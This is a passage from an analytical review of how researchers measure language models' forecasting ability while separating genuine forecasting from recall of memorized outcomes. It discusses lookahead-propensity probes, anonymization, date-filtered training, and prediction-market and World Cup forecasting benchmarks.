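Li and colleagues explain this by distinguishing retrieval from reasoning. A model that answers at once can retrieve a stored outcome. If it has to write out reasons first, its answer depends more on those reasons, which are less reliable than knowing what happened. For a future event, the model has no outcome to retrieve, so reasoning improves its answer. The instruction would already have disrupted retrieval, so adding reasoning would change the answer less.

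A simpler explanation is that writing out reasons makes a model less confident. Suppose its direct answers always give 0.95 to the side it favors, and it is right 95 percent of the time about the past and 60 percent of the time about the future. If reasoning lowers every 0.95 to 0.8, the Brier score on past questions worsens from 0.05 to 0.07 and the score on future questions improves from 0.36 to 0.28, even if the model reaches its answers in the same way. Counting how often reasoning changes which side the model favors would help separate the two explanations, because a model that abandons correct answers about the past has changed more than its confidence.

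The result on future questions is also relevant to Christiano's proposal to compare a model's direct predictions with those it reaches by imitating human reasoning. The models did better with reasoning than with direct prediction, on events whose outcomes they mostly could not have memorized. But all nine models had received further training after text prediction, so the useful reasoning steps may not have come from imitating people.

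### Hiding which event it is

Another approach is to remove names and dates so that the model can't tell which event a text describes. This can fail because the remaining details can still identify the event. A report of a World Cup final that went to penalties after one player scored a hat-trick for the losing side could only describe the 2022 final, even without the team names. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that hiding names did not stop models from recalling financial outcomes.

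Removing names also removes information that a forecaster who doesn't know the result would use. Someone asked to predict "Team A against Team B" can do little better than the base rate. If a model's accuracy falls when researchers hide the names, the model may have lost access to the stored result or only to its knowledge of how good the teams are. Running the same test on matches played after the model's training cutoff would help distinguish the two, because the fall there can only come from lost knowledge of the teams. A larger fall on matches from before the cutoff would point to recall.

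### Asking for the outcome directly

Gao and colleagues keep the names and dates and remove everything else. They studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a cutoff in December 2023, which many researchers could use to predict share prices from news headlines. For each headline, they also sent a separate query giving only the company and the date of the next trading day. It asked whether the share price went up or down that day and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. They then added two of the probabilities that the model gave to its possible answers:

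lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

Lookahead bias is the use of later information in what should be a forecast. A lookahead propensity near 1 means that the model predicts a direction when memory is its only source of information, and a value near 0 means that it gives no answer.

On July 28, 2020, news came out that the photography company Kodak would receive a government loan of 765 million dollars to make drug ingredients. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up", so asking it whether the original headline was good news would have given little evidence of how well it reads headlines.

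The propensity was at least 0.95 for about 23 percent of the 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, while for 42 percent nearly all the probability went to "unknown". For 2024, after the cutoff, the propensity never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries. The measure therefore depends on the cutoff, but the drop has more than one possible cause. The model may have learned to answer "unknown" whenever a date is later than its training data, since most finished models receive some training in when to decline.

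The measure also records whether the model commits to an answer, even a wrong one. On the half of the days with the higher propensities, returns were 0.31 percentage points higher with a confident "up" than with no view. If a typical share moves by 2 percent in a day, perfect recall of the direction would make that difference about 2 points. Very roughly, then, the model was right about 58 percent of the time on those days. Kodak is an extreme case, and much of what looks like memory in this test may be guesswork.

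Gao and colleagues next asked whether stored outcomes affect the forecasts. They had the model rate each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price, and estimated how much the next day's return rose with each step up in the rating:

rise in return = 0.141 + 0.162 × lookahead propensity

in percentage points. The ratings therefore predicted returns about twice as well when the model seemed to know the outcome. When they used transcripts of companies' earnings calls to predict investment, the pattern was the same but weaker and only just statistically significant.

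Recall is a plausible reason, but headlines may also have larger effects on days when the propensity is high. The propensity was highest in 2020, when share prices moved violently, and it is probably higher for companies that attract a lot of news. Gao and colleagues report that the extra effect was no longer significant in 2024, but that result can't distinguish between the two explanations. The propensity was almost exactly zero throughout that year, so there was hardly any variation from which to estimate an effect, even if busy news days had a real one.

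In 2024, after the model's training cutoff, each one-step increase in its headline rating was still associated with a higher return. The difference was 0.44 points, about twice the 0.21 points of the earlier period. The model could not have recalled the 2024 returns, so its headline ratings have predictive value that doesn't come from memory.

### Models whose training text stops early

The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, as several groups in finance have done. According to Gao and colleagues, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and two co-workers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens filtered by date. Such a model can forecast events that are now years in the past without having trained on their outcomes, so researchers can score thousands of forecasts at once.

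A set of such models with successive cutoffs would also improve on the comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two networks of the same design, one trained up to the end of 2018 and the other up to the end of 2019, could answer the same questions about 2019. The second would know the outcomes and would still have better background knowledge, but the two would otherwise be the same.

The main drawback is the expense, which limits the size of the models. A small network has a higher memorization threshold and less room for forecasting rules, so a larger one trained on the same text might forecast well even if the small one doesn't. The text must also be dated reliably. A few undated pages that mention a famous result could reveal it, so researchers would have to check for such leaks with recall probes on events after the cutoff.

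### Forecasts made before the event

Forecasts that researchers record before an event avoid all these difficulties, because no text contains the outcome yet. The drawback is having to wait.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected such forecasts in an ongoing benchmark, Prophet Arena. The questions come from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as a probability for the event. Their results cover 1,367 events settled before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five models they highlight, 0.184 compared with 0.187 for the market, each with a margin of error of 0.006.

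But the models were given the market price and a selection of recent news. A program that copied the price would have scored 0.187. In a smaller experiment with 100 events, the models did worst without news or prices, and almost as well with prices alone as with both. The benchmark therefore shows that models can use a good forecast when given one, and perhaps adjust it slightly. GPT-5's adjustments were not good enough to make money, since betting one dollar on each market according to its forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per dollar.

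Two benchmarks from the 2026 World Cup come closer to testing what a network has learned about football. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, seven models forecast all 104 matches both with and without web search. Without search, they received only basic information such as the teams, the stage and the kick-off time. The benchmark adds up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a defeat, so equal probabilities score 0.667. Giving each side 37.5 percent and the draw 25 percent would score about 0.66.

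A day before kick-off, the models averaged 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, while closing odds scored 0.498. The base-rate forecast scored 0.66, so the models without search achieved about three quarters of the bookmakers' improvement over it, using only stored knowledge and the names of the teams. They could not have recalled the results, so this is good evidence of a process model, though a crude one might be enough. Many matches in a 48-team tournament are uneven, and knowing that Spain is much stronger than Cape Verde already helps a lot. The models' forecasts also had an average correlation of 0.943, as we would expect if they had all learned similar ratings from largely the same text.

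Search improved the forecasts, but part of the gain may have come from other forecasters' predictions. The models' explanations mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often with search than without it. Forecasting two hours before kick-off instead of a day before helped very little.

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on the same tournament. Nine received a prepared package of squads, recent results, news and, where available, odds, and the other four searched for information themselves. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with search, picked the right result in 70.7 percent of matches. The most popular choice in a group of fans was right in 69.7 percent, the bookmaker BetVictor's favorite in 68.3 percent, and the leading outcome on Polymarket, another prediction market, in 65.4 percent.

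The margin over BetVictor is two or three matches in 104, which could easily be luck, especially since this was the best of 13 systems. Wang and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive because the forecasts came from different times and did not all cover the same matches. The comparisons also did not include simple team ratings such as Elo, which would have been a useful baseline because a model that is only as accurate as those ratings may have learned little beyond which teams are strong.

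Betting odds implied an 89 percent chance that Spain would beat Cape Verde. All 13 systems predicted a Spanish win by three or four goals, but the match ended 0–0. All 13 also named France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina as the semi-finalists and missed England. A model trained on text from 2027 will probably get the Cape Verde match right by recalling the result, which is no evidence that it can forecast football.

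Even the forecasts made without search don't show what text prediction alone produces, because developers have trained the systems in these benchmarks further to follow instructions and reason through problems. That training could have taught the systems to combine team strengths into sensible probabilities or to avoid overconfidence, but it could also have made their probabilities worse. To test text prediction directly, researchers could take a network straight after pretraining, give it the opening of a match report dated after its cutoff, and measure its log loss on the first mention of the winner. They could compare this with the loss from base rates and from the odds, then repeat the test after each later stage of training.

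### Does recall help forecasting?

Recall makes forecasting ability harder to measure, but it may also improve forecasts, since past results are an important part of what a network learns about a team. Incorrect memories could make forecasts worse. Yang and colleagues found that models' memories of past events were often only approximate. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly recalled which song had replaced another at the top of the American chart in July 2023 but mixed up the date. Llama 4 Scout's output included supposed memories of events in every category, and almost all of those about weather and politics were wrong. Yang and colleagues did not establish how much such errors affect forecasts.

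Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested this on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected 1,300 settled Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024 and asked each model whether it remembered the outcome. An answer scored 0 if the outcome was wrong, 0.5 if the outcome was right but the supporting details contained factual errors, and 1 if the outcome was right and the details had no such errors. For any other question, they could then find the ten settled questions with the most similar wording, excluding those about the same event, and average the model's recall scores on them.

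In their main result, models that better recalled the ten similar events had lower Brier scores. The Brier score was about 0.065 lower at the highest possible recall score than at the lowest. The researchers compared models answering the same question, so the link doesn't merely reflect some topics being easier than others. It disappeared when they used unrelated questions instead of similar ones.

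The main text describes this as a result about forecasts of events after the cutoff. But according to the appendix, the regression uses the settled questions from 2023 and 2024 and the probabilities that the models gave when the prompt told them to rely on memory if they had any. A model that remembers one Senate race is likely to remember another, so most of this relationship could come from recall of past events rather than forecasting.

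A second set of regressions uses questions that were still open, with closing dates from September 2026 onward. Because the outcomes were not yet known, Bhaskara and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the current Polymarket price. Better recall of similar events was associated with forecasts closer to the price, by 0.028 in squared distance. The result held for absolute distance but was not significant for log loss. It also disappeared when they compared questions within each subject area instead of comparing models on the same question. The regressions cover 1,897 separate questions, although the paper describes a set of only 1,350.

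A forecast can be close to the market price and still be wrong. A model that used information the traders had missed would score worse on this measure. Traders also remember past events, so a model that recalls the same events may agree with them for that reason, whether or not their shared forecast is right.

Bhaskara and colleagues sorted the ten similar events by whether a model recalled them correctly, partly, wrongly or not at all. Compared with partial recall, each event recalled wrongly was associated with an error about 0.02 higher, and each event not recalled at all with an error about 0.007 higher. Correct recall was no better than partial recall. They conclude that developers should prioritize reducing false memories over adding knowledge. It is unclear from the paper which questions this regression used, so the errors may again be errors of recall rather than forecasting.

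The paper acknowledges that its design is observational. A common cause, such as the amount of training text on a topic, could produce the whole pattern. A model that trained on plenty of text about Turkish politics will have learned who won past elections and who is popular now. A model that trained on very little may invent a winner for the last election and give an overconfident forecast for the next one, without the first mistake causing the second.

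Researchers could separate these explanations by further training copies of one model, each on the true results of a different random selection of recent league matches, and having every copy forecast the next round. If the copies did better on teams whose results they had learned, recall would have helped. Training more copies on false results would show how much wrong memories harm forecasts.
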